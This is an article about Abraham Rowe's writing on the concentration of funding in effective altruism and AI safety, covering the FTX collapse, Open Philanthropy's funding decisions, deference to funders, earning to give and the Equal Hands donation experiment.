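# Abraham Rowe on funding gaps in effective altruism and AI safety

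## Abraham Rowe and the funding of effective altruism before and after FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members support work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks that could kill or harm people on a worldwide scale. The GCR funding category includes AI safety. A few very rich donors pay for most of the movement's work. Abraham Rowe, who has run or managed organisations in the movement for about a decade, has been writing since 2020 about the dangers of relying on so few donors. Much of his writing on this concerns funding gaps. A funding gap is the difference between what an organisation or field could use well and what it has raised. Many gaps opened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost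 one of its largest donors.

### Rowe's career

Rowe came to EA through concern for animals. *abrahamrowe's Quick takes* (2021), Rowe's thread of short posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, includes an August 2024 look back at ten years of involvement. In 2016 Rowe joined Mercy For Animals to run campaigns pressing large companies to treat chickens better. That year Rowe also founded Utility Farm, a nonprofit that later merged with another group to become Wild Animal Initiative, which tries to build an academic field around the welfare of animals in nature. Rowe was its first executive director.

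From 2020 to 2024 Rowe was chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies charitable interventions. The job covered everything except the research: finance, hiring, communications, fundraising, and "fiscal sponsorship", which means providing smaller projects with a legal entity and administrative support. The staff under Rethink Priorities' legal umbrella grew from around 10 to over 100. Rowe then ran Good Structures, a small consultancy that did administrative work for nonprofit founders. Its clients included AI governance and safety organisations, according to IAPS, an AI policy institute where Rowe is treasurer and a board member. Rowe was next director of operations at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, and is now chief executive of Fairer Fields, a Washington nonprofit that works with farmers and agricultural companies on more humane methods.

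So Rowe knows the movement's money mostly from having to raise it and account for it. Rowe has also advised on giving, and estimates having recommended or commented on about $5 million of grants and changed how perhaps $500,000 of that was used. Rowe's jobs in AI have been in operations.

### Who pays

The largest single source of funding is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gives mainly on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy long divided its work into "global health and wellbeing" and "longtermism". The latter covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community, all justified largely by their effect on the distant future. Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, wrote in *We're no longer "pausing most new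 longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that longtermist work had received about 30% of everything Open Philanthropy had allocated by the end of 2022.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is another important source of funding for AI safety. It allocates money using an algorithm called the S-Process. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost according to how much each is giving away.

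EA Funds pools donations from the public and distributes them through four funds. The Long-Term Future Fund came to concentrate on AI risk, while the Infrastructure Fund supports groups and services that the movement relies on. Open Philanthropy contributed a substantial share of both funds' budgets and at one point employed the chairs of both, so neither was fully independent of it.

The FTX Future Fund joined this list in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, and lasted nine months. It focused on longtermist projects and pioneered "regranting", in which a donor gives budgets to individuals who choose the grants themselves. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, later copied the model.

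### A warning in March 2020

Rowe first wrote about these dependencies two years before the Future Fund existed. In *Notes on how a recession might impact giving and EA*, Rowe (2020) pointed out that the movement had grown almost entirely after the 2008 financial crisis and had never been through a serious downturn. American charitable giving fell by 7.0% in 2008 and 6.2% in 2009. Rowe thought EA charities might be more exposed to a recession than most.

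One reason was the small number of donors. Rowe had helped to build two charities with similar budgets, one inside EA and one outside. The EA charity had fewer than a quarter as many donors, each giving much more on average, so losing a hundred of them would hurt it far more. People who had chosen well-paid careers in order to donate were also concentrated in the technology industry, so a slump there would hit many of them at once. Others gave only through EA Funds, so charities had no direct relationship with them to call on in an emergency. Rowe also presumed that Open Philanthropy's capacity to give had fallen by about as much as Facebook's shares, which had dropped about 25% in a month.

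Two charities are thin evidence, and Rowe admitted to having no wider data. The Facebook estimate was probably too steep. In November 2022, Karnofsky (2022) noted in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the company's stock made up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed. But the weak points were real, and within three years two technology fortunes shrank or vanished in the same season. Rowe did not foresee the cause, a fraud at a single donor's company, which doesn't have the warning signs of a recession.

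### November 2022

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. By then Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost about two-thirds of its market value since January.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but FTX's collapse still affected its grantmaking. On 10 November Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. Former FTX grantees would now be applying to Open Philanthropy, whose own capital had shrunk over the year while its rate of spending and the number of people doing longtermist work kept rising. It would therefore have to turn down a larger share of applicants. During the pause, Open Philanthropy would honour existing commitments and could still make urgent grants that looked clearly strong.

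Readers disagreed about whether a higher bar was the right response. One commenter, Jakob, argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so. He said it had often complained of a shortage of good projects ready to start, and now there were many that trusted people had already vetted and that were already running. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted them to a lower standard in a year of plentiful money, so its approval was weak evidence of their quality. Some might never find another funder, and giving them three months of money to wind down could be kinder and cheaper than funding them for another year. Both were partly right. Losing a big donor leaves better projects unfunded, which makes each additional dollar more valuable but also means that a funder with a fixed budget has to be more selective.

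Rethink Priorities was among the organisations affected by FTX's collapse. On 23 November its executives and board, including Rowe, published *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* (Wildeford, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The statement reported no layoffs or pay cuts, but the organisation had mostly stopped further hiring in three teams whose plans had partly assumed FTX money, and it expected a funding gap for years to come. Its lawyers were looking into clawbacks, the recovery of past donations by a bankrupt donor's creditors. Rowe was the contact for other organisations with the same worry.

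The statement also said that in August 2022, three months before the collapse, Rethink Priorities had rehearsed the loss of its FTX funding as a crisis exercise. The leaders said they did this because the sum was large and cryptocurrency ventures often fail, and that they had no inside information. They conceded that they could have done more to share such risk assessments with the rest of the movement. An organisation can see its exposure to one donor clearly and still have little reason to publish it, because the donor will read what it publishes.

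Most of the argument in the comments was about an objection from Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, that the signatories had condemned any potential fraud at FTX "unequivocally" before anyone knew what had happened there. Others answered that an organisation's public statement cannot include every qualification.

### The higher bar and the gaps of 2023

The pause ended after about seven weeks. To decide what it could afford, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two grants it would make if it could make only one. Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with a sustainable annual budget. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and spending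 about 5.5% would use it up in 50. Karnofsky did not consider that difference huge, though the faster schedule allows nearly 50% more spending each year.

Measured in dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking from the previous year and a half cleared the new bar outright. The figure was about 70% including grants it would now fund only under certain conditions, and Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. Yet he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. Grants became harder to get mainly because the other big funder had disappeared and there were more applicants.

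The funding shortage also affected smaller funders. By the time of its *April 2023 grant recommendations*, the Long-Term Future Fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it considered good enough to make. In August, the head of EA Funds, calebp (2023), reported in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the two funds a fixed grant and would instead add $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Even with the match, both funds expected to fall well short of their funding needs.

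| | Long-Term Future Fund | Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount it could grant well, per month | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected donations, per month | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Donations plus match, per month | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Shortfall, per month | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Shortfall over six months | $3.84 million | $3.6 million |

calebp calculated that, with the match, an extra $1.27 million from the public would close the first gap and $1.2 million the second. The first figure looks too low. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted $6 million over the six months. At two to one, that would take $2 million from donors and $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which is $500,000 above the cap. With the cap, donors would have had to give about $1.78 million more than expected.

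By 21 December 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its whole match. At two to one, that implies other donors gave about $1.75 million in under five months, compared with a forecast of $720,000 for the full six. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match. Donors were evidently more willing to fund work on AI risk than the upkeep of the effective altruism movement.

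The match was also meant to make the two organisations more independent of each other. Both chairs agreed to give up their posts at EA Funds, and calebp hoped that applicants would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some of EA Funds' grantmakers had been giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than its staff thought necessary. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) counted five other grantmakers that started in 2023, four of them focused on longtermism or AI, though they described their survey as anecdotal.

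The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. Its managers said in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had other valuable work to do and that many more grantmakers now covered AI safety. By then, funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a seed grant of about $0.9 million.

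### What Rowe made of FTX

A year after FTX collapsed, Rowe published a general argument for having more donors who earn to give. Rowe gave a more personal account in the reflections of August 2024, introducing them as an exercise that made many claims without offering evidence.

Rowe wrote there that the closest Rowe had come to leaving EA was in April 2022, when FTX money was near its height. Rowe drafted a post about what Rowe believed was probably illegal and harmful election manipulation within the movement and considered resigning from Rethink Priorities, but published nothing. In 2024, Rowe was still unsure whether this suspicion had been correct. Rowe added that Bankman-Fried and others had later been accused of related crimes but that, as far as Rowe could tell, no charges had followed. Prosecutors did bring campaign-finance charges over FTX money, and one FTX executive pleaded guilty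 in 2023. Because the draft was never published, outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned the same conduct.

Rowe called the collapse awful but also admitted to feeling some relief, even validation, after feeling bad about how things were going when money was plentiful. Afterwards, Rowe worried most that so few of the movement's leaders had changed. Rowe had lost some faith in them as moral guides, "especially after the FTX political events", but did not name any of them or say who should have left.

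In the same reflections, Rowe was 30% confident that EA would be good for the world in the long run, down from 90% in 2014. FTX accounts for only part of that drop. When commenters pressed Rowe, Rowe thought it unlikely that the harm from FTX alone outweighed the good the movement had done, and listed other ways EA might go wrong, such as accidentally speeding up AI development.

The subject came up again in September 2026, when Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Manifund had hired Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister trading firm and went to prison for her part in the fraud. ("Carol" is Ellison's pen name.) Austin Chen of Manifund argued that she had admitted her faults, helped to make creditors whole and deserved a chance to contribute. Supporters cited her statements in court, but Rowe was unpersuaded because Ellison faced a longer sentence if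 she did not cooperate and express regret. He would have given far more weight to her coming forward before the collapse. Rowe hoped that the hire would prove worthwhile, but he expected Manifund's decision, which it had made alone, to do a great deal of harm to the rest of the movement.

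## The case against depending on one or two large funders

In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023), Rowe argues that depending on one or two large funders leaves charities fragile, because a single donor's change of mind can close them. The essay favours earning to give, which means choosing or keeping a paid career in order to donate a substantial part of the income. In *On deference to funders* (2025), Rowe argues that this dependence also distorts judgement, because people come to believe what their funder believes. Rowe drafted the second piece in the same month as the first but posted it 16 months later.

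### Fifty supporters or one

Utility Farm, a nonprofit that later became part of Wild Animal Initiative, ran at first on about $300 a month from Rowe's own salary of around $35,000. Then a donor gave it roughly $500, enough to buy supplies or hire a contractor. A few gifts of several thousand dollars paid for its first real research projects. By 2018, when it could hire staff, it had perhaps 50 supporters. Rowe recalled that no individual dominated its funding, so losing the largest donor would have been a disappointment but "not a financial catastrophe".

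By 2023 Rowe was at Rethink Priorities, which had about 100 times Utility Farm's revenue and 30 times its staff. But it had only two to four times as many small donors, and roughly as many people gave it over $1,000 as had once given that much to Utility Farm. Rowe thought this was common in EA, with many organisations having a lot of people who gave $25 to $100 each and one to three very large donors who together supplied 95% or more of the budget. These are one insider's impressions, and Rowe suspected that charities doing more direct work had more donors.

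A charity that gets nearly all its money from one funder will probably close if that funder leaves, whether the funder judged the work to be poor or changed its strategy, lost its fortune or hired a new grantmaker. When a charity has dozens of donors, losing a few does little damage. If a large share of them leave, many people have separately concluded that the work isn't worth funding, which Rowe regarded as important information about the charity. With a broad base of donors, the charities that close are therefore more likely to be those whose work isn't worth funding.

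Having many donors makes an organisation's funding more secure only if those donors make up their own minds. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who said he earned enough to be a mid-sized donor, commented on Rowe's essay that he would hesitate to fund an organisation that Open Philanthropy had dropped unless he understood its reasons and felt comfortable disagreeing. He expected its staff to have thought about the question for longer than he had. He would hesitate less in technical AI safety, his own field, but still a bit. If most donors reason like Nanda, an organisation with fifty donors could lose them all almost as suddenly as it could lose a single funder.

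Utility Farm is also an imperfect example. Rowe recalled that its largest individual gift in 2018 was $20,000. It hired no one until EA Funds gave it $40,000 soon afterwards. That money came from many donors, but a small committee decided where it went.

Rowe extended the argument from single charities to the whole movement. Most people who work in EA depend on "a couple dozen people" for their living, so one bad decision by one of them can harm everyone. A powerful donor may also fund only what fits their own values and ignore what the rest of the movement thinks. Damage from one donor had already spread widely in the case of FTX, though the cause was fraud rather than a poor choice of grants.

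More funders would limit the damage from any one of them, but would also make harmful projects harder to stop. Nanda alluded to this problem, known as the "unilateralist's curse." If many people can each decide alone to support a risky project, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them says yes. A single dominant funder can stop a harmful project by refusing to fund it, while fifty independent funders would have to coordinate. This matters most in fields where a project can do serious harm, and much less for a charity whose worst likely outcome is wasted money.

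### How much money is diversity worth?

Gregory Lewis, another commenter on Rowe's essay, agreed that an organisation should prefer many donors to one if all else is equal. But he objected that all else is rarely equal, because a very large donor can give so much more. Rethink Priorities had started later than Utility Farm and grown far larger and faster. Lewis doubted that anyone at Utility Farm would have refused to swap places with Rethink Priorities, even if that meant taking on its fundraising worries.

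Rowe roughly estimated that a charity might do better with $800,000 from a reasonably sized group of donors than with $1 million from one donor, but not than with $2 million from one donor. By that estimate, donor diversity is worth giving up perhaps 20% of the budget, even after counting the financial risk to the charity and the side effects on the wider movement.

Lewis didn't derive the 20%, but a simple calculation suggests it is reasonable. Suppose one donor gives $1 million a year, has a 5% chance of leaving for good each year after the first, and is never replaced. Over ten years the charity can expect about $8.0 million, the same as from a group that gives $800,000 every year without fail. If the risk of leaving is 10% a year, the expected total from the single donor falls to $6.5 million and the group is clearly better. But if the single donor gives $2 million a year, the annual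 risk has to reach about 23% before the group is better.

The calculation leaves out the harm done when a charity has to close in a hurry, which strengthens the case for a group of donors. It also ignores that groups shrink too, which helps the case for a single donor. I still expect few charities would turn down twice the money on these odds, and Rowe did not suggest that they should. In the essay, Rowe asks for mid-sized donors alongside the large ones. In the comments, Rowe said that an organisation of Rethink Priorities' size should ideally get no more than 40% of its funding from any one source.

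### Good Ventures withdraws

Seven months after Rowe's essay, the organisation that had grown out of Utility Farm learned that it would lose its largest funder. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. It said that working across so many areas had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and it said the exits did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

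In *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which he led. He acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. He argued that more donors would make these fields more stable and reduce the time and energy it took Good Ventures to be so much larger than other donors.

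Dustin Moskovitz made a similar point in the discussion that followed Berger's announcement. He said energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than his capital. He also said that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, since he did not control its board. As the only large donor, he said, he took the blame even for things he had chosen not to fund.

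Wild animal welfare was one of the areas Good Ventures stopped funding. Open Philanthropy had been giving Wild Animal Initiative $2 million a year, about half its budget. The cuts were a small share of Good Ventures' total funding, but they removed this field's main source of money all at once. The decision did not reflect the quality of the work, so it was the kind of loss Rowe had warned about.

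Wild Animal Initiative nevertheless survived, for reasons its executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, explained in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). Open Philanthropy would honour its existing grant until June 2026, which gave the charity about two years to adjust. The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, then made a non-binding commitment to replace the money until the end of 2026, worth about $1 million to the charity. Meyer Shorb thought the charity would probably still have to cut its roughly $4 million budget by 40%, mostly by giving less to academic researchers.

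The cut turned out to be much smaller. According to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* (2025), the charity's 2025 budget was $3.77 million, and it was aiming for $4.1 million in 2026. Some of the harm was to projects that had not started. Meyer Shorb had hoped Open Philanthropy would help start new ones, such as a field trial of wild animal contraception, and the Navigation Fund planned no further grants in the area before 2027.

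This gives some support to both Rowe and Lewis. The charity survived largely because a second very rich donor happened to be interested, and most fields can't count on such luck. At the end of 2025 it still described itself as heavily reliant on a few funders within EA, and it cited Rowe's essay when asking for smaller gifts. But Open Philanthropy's $2 million a year was far more than Utility Farm's 50 supporters could have provided, and it's hard to believe that the charity would have achieved more without it.

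In 2024 Good Ventures declined to fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now open to supporting that work and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants. This was good news for people in those fields, but it also meant that one donor's view had twice changed their prospects.

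### Deferring to funders

Rowe's argument about judgement comes from *On deference to funders*, which Rowe posted unfinished for an EA Forum event that encourages people to publish drafts. Rowe asked readers to treat the post as "extremely low-confidence".

The post begins by contrasting EA with the other charitable communities Rowe had worked in, where staff saw funders as useful outsiders whose opinions about the work deserved little or no weight. Rowe thought people in EA often adopt a funder's opinion on strategy because the funder holds it. One organisation made a major change of direction after about three sentences of written feedback, without first discussing it with the funder or anyone else. On two other occasions, leaders of EA organisations told Rowe they did not fully understand an argument but had moved heavily towards it because a funder believed it and had thought about it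 a lot.

Rowe left out the names to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot check these stories. The three sentences may have been very good advice, or the organisation may already have had doubts Rowe did not know about.

Rowe also accepted that there are good reasons to listen to funders. They see how a project fits into its field, can compare it with the alternatives, and don't share its founders' bias towards expecting success. Many have thought about the problem for a long time. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on technical AI safety, had made a stronger version of this point in a comment on the 2023 essay. He said grantmakers in his field typically knew far more than he did about what was promising to fund, partly because they had private information and could see which other projects were competing for the money. He thought the field needed additional technical grantmakers more than a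 greater variety of funding organisations.

Rowe argues that large funders lack information that other people have, most of it negative. If a grantee makes a bad impression on a funder as dominant as Open Philanthropy, the grantee's entire staff could lose their jobs. Grantees therefore have a strong incentive to play down mistakes and risks. They usually do this through what they mention and how they frame it, without setting out to mislead. Other organisations in the field know about the problems but keep quiet, because criticising a rival looks like an attempt to get its money. Groups that are good at politics can then raise more than their peers think they deserve. Silence can also protect individuals. Rowe's understanding was that employees at many animal welfare organisations knew about pervasive sexual harassment by certain people for several years before major funders heard of it.

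Even a well-informed funder may have different priorities from the EA community. Rowe pointed to Open Philanthropy's relatively small spending on animal welfare and its past work on criminal justice reform as signs of this. Rowe did not object to a private funder following its own values. The danger comes when people treat its choices as guidance on what the movement should value.

Finally, choosing grants is a different skill from doing the work. By Rowe's count, only about one and a half of the six managers of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund had direct experience in animal welfare. Rowe believed that the fund did great work but made many wasteful grants that more experienced people would have avoided. Rowe also thought that the best people doing direct work in the field judged projects better than its best grantmakers, but did not compare their records, and acknowledged that people who do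 the work may favour their friends and the methods they have already tried.

### What grantmakers hear

Two grantmakers have supported parts of this account. Eleanor McAree, who manages a modest grant portfolio in animal welfare, wrote in reply to Rowe's post that a grantee had told her the week before that one of its programmes wasn't working. She found the candour refreshing because it was so rare. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, a grantmaker named James wrote that he always seemed to hear bad news about organisations through informal channels, not from the organisations. He also noticed that people agreed with him more and laughed more at his jokes after he took the job.

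But James did hear the bad news through friends, other funders and other nonprofits, which suggests that rivals are less discreet than Rowe supposed. He also allows for exaggeration. For 95% of groups, he cuts the goals they send him by at least half before judging how valuable they are. He trusts grantees more when they admit to problems. A funder like this is harder to fool than the one in Rowe's argument, though discounting nearly every group's goals can't show him which groups are hiding serious problems.

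The argument is also harder to apply to AI safety. Rowe guessed that funders receive more distorted information in animal welfare and global health than in work on global catastrophic risks, where people may be more willing to say things that hurt their own projects. But in a later comment, Rowe said deference is less of a problem in animal welfare, because most of the social standing there belongs to people who don't hand out money. Deference does the most harm where funders are badly informed and people follow them anyway, but Rowe's best evidence of bad information comes from animal welfare, where, by Rowe's account, people follow funders less.

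### Power and belief

Several readers questioned whether "deference" was the right word. Ozzie Gooen suggested in the comments on the post that much of what Rowe described had more to do with Open Philanthropy's power than with respect for its opinions. An organisation that depends on one funder has a reason to do what that funder likes, even if its staff disagree. This fits some of Rowe's examples, such as projects that went ahead because a funder wanted them, although everyone else involved thought they were a bad idea.

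A commenter, Jason, replied that it can be sensible to change what you do because a funder is powerful, but that this is different from changing what you believe. People dislike acting against their own judgement, so they may persuade themselves that the funder was right. Jason added that a large funder's opinions already greatly influence what gets done and which ideas people hear about, so someone who also gives those opinions extra weight when forming their own view is in effect counting them twice.

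I think separating dependence on a funder's money from trust in its judgement improves Rowe's argument, because the two problems need different treatment. An organisation with several funders can risk ignoring one of them. But the leaders who told Rowe they'd adopted a conclusion without understanding the argument for it did so out of trust, and they might have trusted the same funder just as much if it had supplied a tenth of their budget. Rowe's later suggestion that EA should be more wary of giving funders social prestige, for example by making them keynote speakers, addresses that problem more directly.

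Having many funders doesn't guarantee independence either. Nick Laing, who runs a charity that gets only a minority of its funding through EA, found Rowe's stories hard to believe. He said that in seven years no funder had tried to suggest a major change of course to him. But he described large charities outside EA "chasing the money" by shifting their focus to whatever new funding is available and taking on programmes they have no expertise in.

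## Rowe's remedies: more mid-sized donors and shared decisions

Rowe was asking for new ways to distribute money in June 2022, when FTX was still giving money away, five months before it collapsed. *Critiques of EA that I want to read* (Rowe, 2022) offered ideas to people entering a contest for criticisms of effective altruism. Rowe did not endorse everything on the list, and left out several criticisms for fear that they would harm Rowe or Rethink Priorities.

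Rowe also suggested involving more people in funding decisions. Rowe wrote that many people in EA believe groups make better decisions than individuals, yet a few individuals choose the movement's grants. FTX's regranting was a welcome exception, but it only slightly increased the number of people choosing grants. Rowe suggested that EA Funds could divide its money by the number of donors who favoured each cause instead of the number of dollars each cause attracted. Large groups of donors could also try choosing grants by consensus, which Rowe expected would improve the average grant but block some unusual good ones.

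Other items concerned how funders treat charities. Funders sometimes held back, hoping another funder would pay, and left the charity with too little. Some did not say how long their support would last. Rowe also complained that charities interpreted "room for more funding" differently. Some gave the cost of surviving another year, others the amount they could imagine spending, and others the cost of a plan lasting several years. Funding gaps reported by different organisations may therefore not be comparable.

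### An extra $100 million a year

Most of those changes depended on the existing funders. In the November 2023 essay on earning to give, Rowe proposed adding new ones. Rowe calculated that if 5,000 more people each gave $20,000 a year, charities would gain $100 million a year and far more people would have a say in how the movement spent its money. Regranting and recruiting very rich donors would add only a handful of decision-makers.

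Rowe compared two ways for a new charity to raise $1 million without relying on one large donor. Gifts of about $25 would require some 40,000 donors, which is hopeless for a small organisation without the fame of a politician like Bernie Sanders. A few dozen mid-sized donors would be much easier to find, and Rowe thought a few dozen emails a year might be enough to keep them informed. But a few dozen donors would be enough only if they gave near the top of Rowe's range, since raising $1 million takes 40 people giving $25,000 each or 1,000 people giving $1,000 each.

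Toby Tremlett, who helps to run the EA Forum, asked how much of this money an organisation like Rethink Priorities would need before it could worry less about what powerful people thought. For an organisation with a $10 million budget, Rowe imagined at most $4 million from one funder, a couple of donors giving $500,000 to $1 million, a few giving between $20,000 and $500,000, and a wide base of smaller donors. Mid-sized donors would supply 15% to 20% of the total, equivalent to 75 to 100 gifts of $20,000. The other 40% to 45% would have to come from other sources, so the organisation would also need several more rich donors. Rowe hoped that a campaign to recruit mid-sized donors would turn up some of them.

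Tremlett also wondered whether a charity with many donors would drift towards whatever offended none of them. Rowe had reservations about earning to give, which had put some people off EA in the past and could seem to rank members by income. After taking a giving pledge, Rowe had begun to base some self-worth on salary.

### Who should earn to give

In the August 2024 reflections, Rowe put the probability that most people interested in EA should earn to give at 85%, up from 60% in 2014. "I wouldn't want fewer people doing direct work — I'd want fewer people trying to," Rowe wrote, explaining that the movement had enough talent for most jobs, especially junior ones, but too few independent donors.

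The value of that advice depends on how much a charity loses when its favourite applicant goes elsewhere. Rowe had recently hired for about 20 operations roles and guessed that around 15 of them had a second candidate worth hiring. But the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events, commented on Rowe's essay that the best candidate often seemed far ahead of the next, perhaps twice as valuable. She said her organisation sometimes left a post empty because nobody was good enough. Another commenter, Elizabeth, suggested that in AI alignment research the second choice might be only a tenth as good.

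Rowe answered that interviews and work tests predict later performance only moderately well, so an apparent gap between two candidates may not be real. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the gap is small, and nobody finds out how the rejected candidate would have done. Rowe's evidence comes from operations, so it supports advising a generalist who keeps narrowly missing junior jobs to earn money instead, but is much weaker support for giving a promising alignment researcher the same advice.

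### Would small donors think for themselves?

Neel Nanda objected that more donors would not bring more independence if they all copied the largest one, and Rowe conceded that this was one of the better arguments against the proposal. A possible compromise was to have about five times as many pooled funds like those at EA Funds, with more grantmakers holding a wider range of views. Donors could then rely on experts without all relying on the same ones. Nanda liked the idea but noted that it would take a lot of effort.

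That effort would include finding grantmakers, who are already scarce in technical AI safety. And the compromise would protect a charity only if several funds were willing to support it.

Other commenters looked for things small donors could do without second-guessing a professional. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not evaluate everything and preferred applicants with a track record, so a small donor could give an unproven person the chance to build one. Nanda agreed, but he was more wary of replacing money that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, because ending a grant takes more thought than renewing it and so suggests that something is wrong.

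Good Ventures' withdrawal from several causes in 2024 complicated that inference, because Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy. In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) suggested that people who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement more than Good Ventures' could help fill those gaps. A small donor can therefore defer to the researchers and still give differently from Good Ventures, provided the researchers make clear which decisions were their own.

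### Can the movement find 5,000 donors?

Gregory Lewis called recruiting 5,000 people to give $20,000 a year "a huge lift". Tremlett noted that fewer than 10,000 people had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which asks members to donate at least 10% of their income. Someone giving exactly 10% would need to earn $200,000 a year to give $20,000.

Rowe replied that the movement had spent tens of millions of dollars on recruiting and organising its members, but little of it on promoting earning to give. He argued that one could not judge from the small number of pledgers what a serious campaign would achieve, because nobody had run one. calebp, the head of EA Funds, disagreed, saying that Giving What We Can, Founders Pledge, Longview and Effective Giving each cost over $1 million a year to run, which looked to him like a lot of effort to test the idea. Rowe answered that Founders Pledge sought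 only very large donors and that Longview and Effective Giving did not really promote earning to give.

Rowe was right about those three, but Giving What We Can is harder to dismiss. It asks ordinary earners for a substantial share of their income, but doesn't mainly advise them to choose careers for the salary. Later spending has not settled the argument either. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) announced $1,565,333 from Open Philanthropy and other donors for 11 organisations that raise money for highly cost-effective charities, an average of about $142,000 each. Fundraising for charities is also a different task from persuading people to change careers.

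Survey data give a better idea of how far there is to go. Tremlett (2025), in *Debate*, asked Forum users whether too few people in EA were earning to give, and took the current share to be about 15%, from the 2024 EA Survey. David Moss, who works on the survey, replied with figures from 2020, the last time it had asked about donations. The people who said they were earning to give were mostly not giving much:

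| People earning to give, 2020 | |
|---|---|
| Median donation | $2,000 |
| Median share of income | 4.58% |
| Gave nothing | 12.8% |
| Gave less than $1,000 | 38.3% |
| Gave $20,000 or more | 20.7% |

If one in five people earning to give donates $20,000, the movement would need about 24,000 more of them to have 5,000 who give that much. Raising the $100 million would take fewer people, since some give far more than $20,000. Moss added that many respondents were new. Among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014, the median gift was around $20,000 and the median share of income was around 20%. Donations may grow as people advance in their careers, but the least committed early members have probably also stopped answering surveys.

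Rowe's case suggests that changing careers can raise less money than the proposal assumes. In the 2024 reflections, Rowe estimated that better-paid work outside EA would have added about $45,000 to Rowe's donations between 2016 and 2024, or $5,000 a year.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave away about $690 million, while EA's other funders and individual donors gave very roughly $90 million. This comparison leaves out GiveWell, a charity evaluator that raises much of its money from outside the movement. Unless EA organisations find money elsewhere, their average dependence on Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must be close to 90%. A small charity can depend on it far less because its budget hardly affects the average, but mid-sized and large organisations can't all do so.

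Another $100 million a year would lower Open Philanthropy's share to about 79%. Mid-sized donors would then supply a respectable part of the total, not far below what Rowe wanted. But lowering Open Philanthropy's share to 40% without cutting its grants would take about $945 million in new money, or more than 47,000 people giving $20,000 each. The outlook is better for causes such as global health and climate change, which have many donors outside EA.

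Organisations could also spend less. Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Rowe's essay, argued that high salaries and generous perks had made it impossible for a few dozen ordinary donors to support a typical EA charity. Rowe thought costs could fall by a half to two-thirds if organisations were as frugal as possible and paid salaries of $50,000 to $70,000. He had once received a quote of about $14,000 a month for a four-person office with daily lunch. At that rate, an office for ten people would cost $420,000 a year. Rowe reckoned that a plain office without lunches would save $384,000, about as much as 19 donors giving $20,000 each. He was unsure whether such frugality was desirable, and Kaufman warned that underpaid staff waste valuable time trying to save money.

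Most people who commented on Tremlett's question in 2025 wanted more people to earn to give. Joel Tan argued that charities in global health and animal welfare were short of money while applicants competed fiercely for jobs. calebp, again the main dissenter, said that few people who earned to give were aiming to donate millions, that direct work taught people more about where to donate, and that funders already had billions of dollars and too few exciting projects. He also expected large gifts from early employees of AI companies. If he was right, the shortage of money would ease, but the number of people controlling it would hardly rise.

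### How Equal Hands worked

Rowe's other remedy was to share decisions among existing donors. In *Announcing Equal Hands*, Rowe (2024) launched a six-month trial in which every donor had one vote, however much they gave. At the start of each month, participants each pledged at least $25 and voted on how to divide the combined total between animal welfare, global health, global catastrophic risks, EA community building and climate change. Rowe averaged the votes and told each person how much to give to which causes. Participants then chose charities from an approved list, donated directly and sent in their receipts. A backer covered up to $500 a month in broken pledges, and anyone who twice failed to pay had to leave. Because the money never passed through a central fund, Rowe could run the trial without setting up a legal entity.

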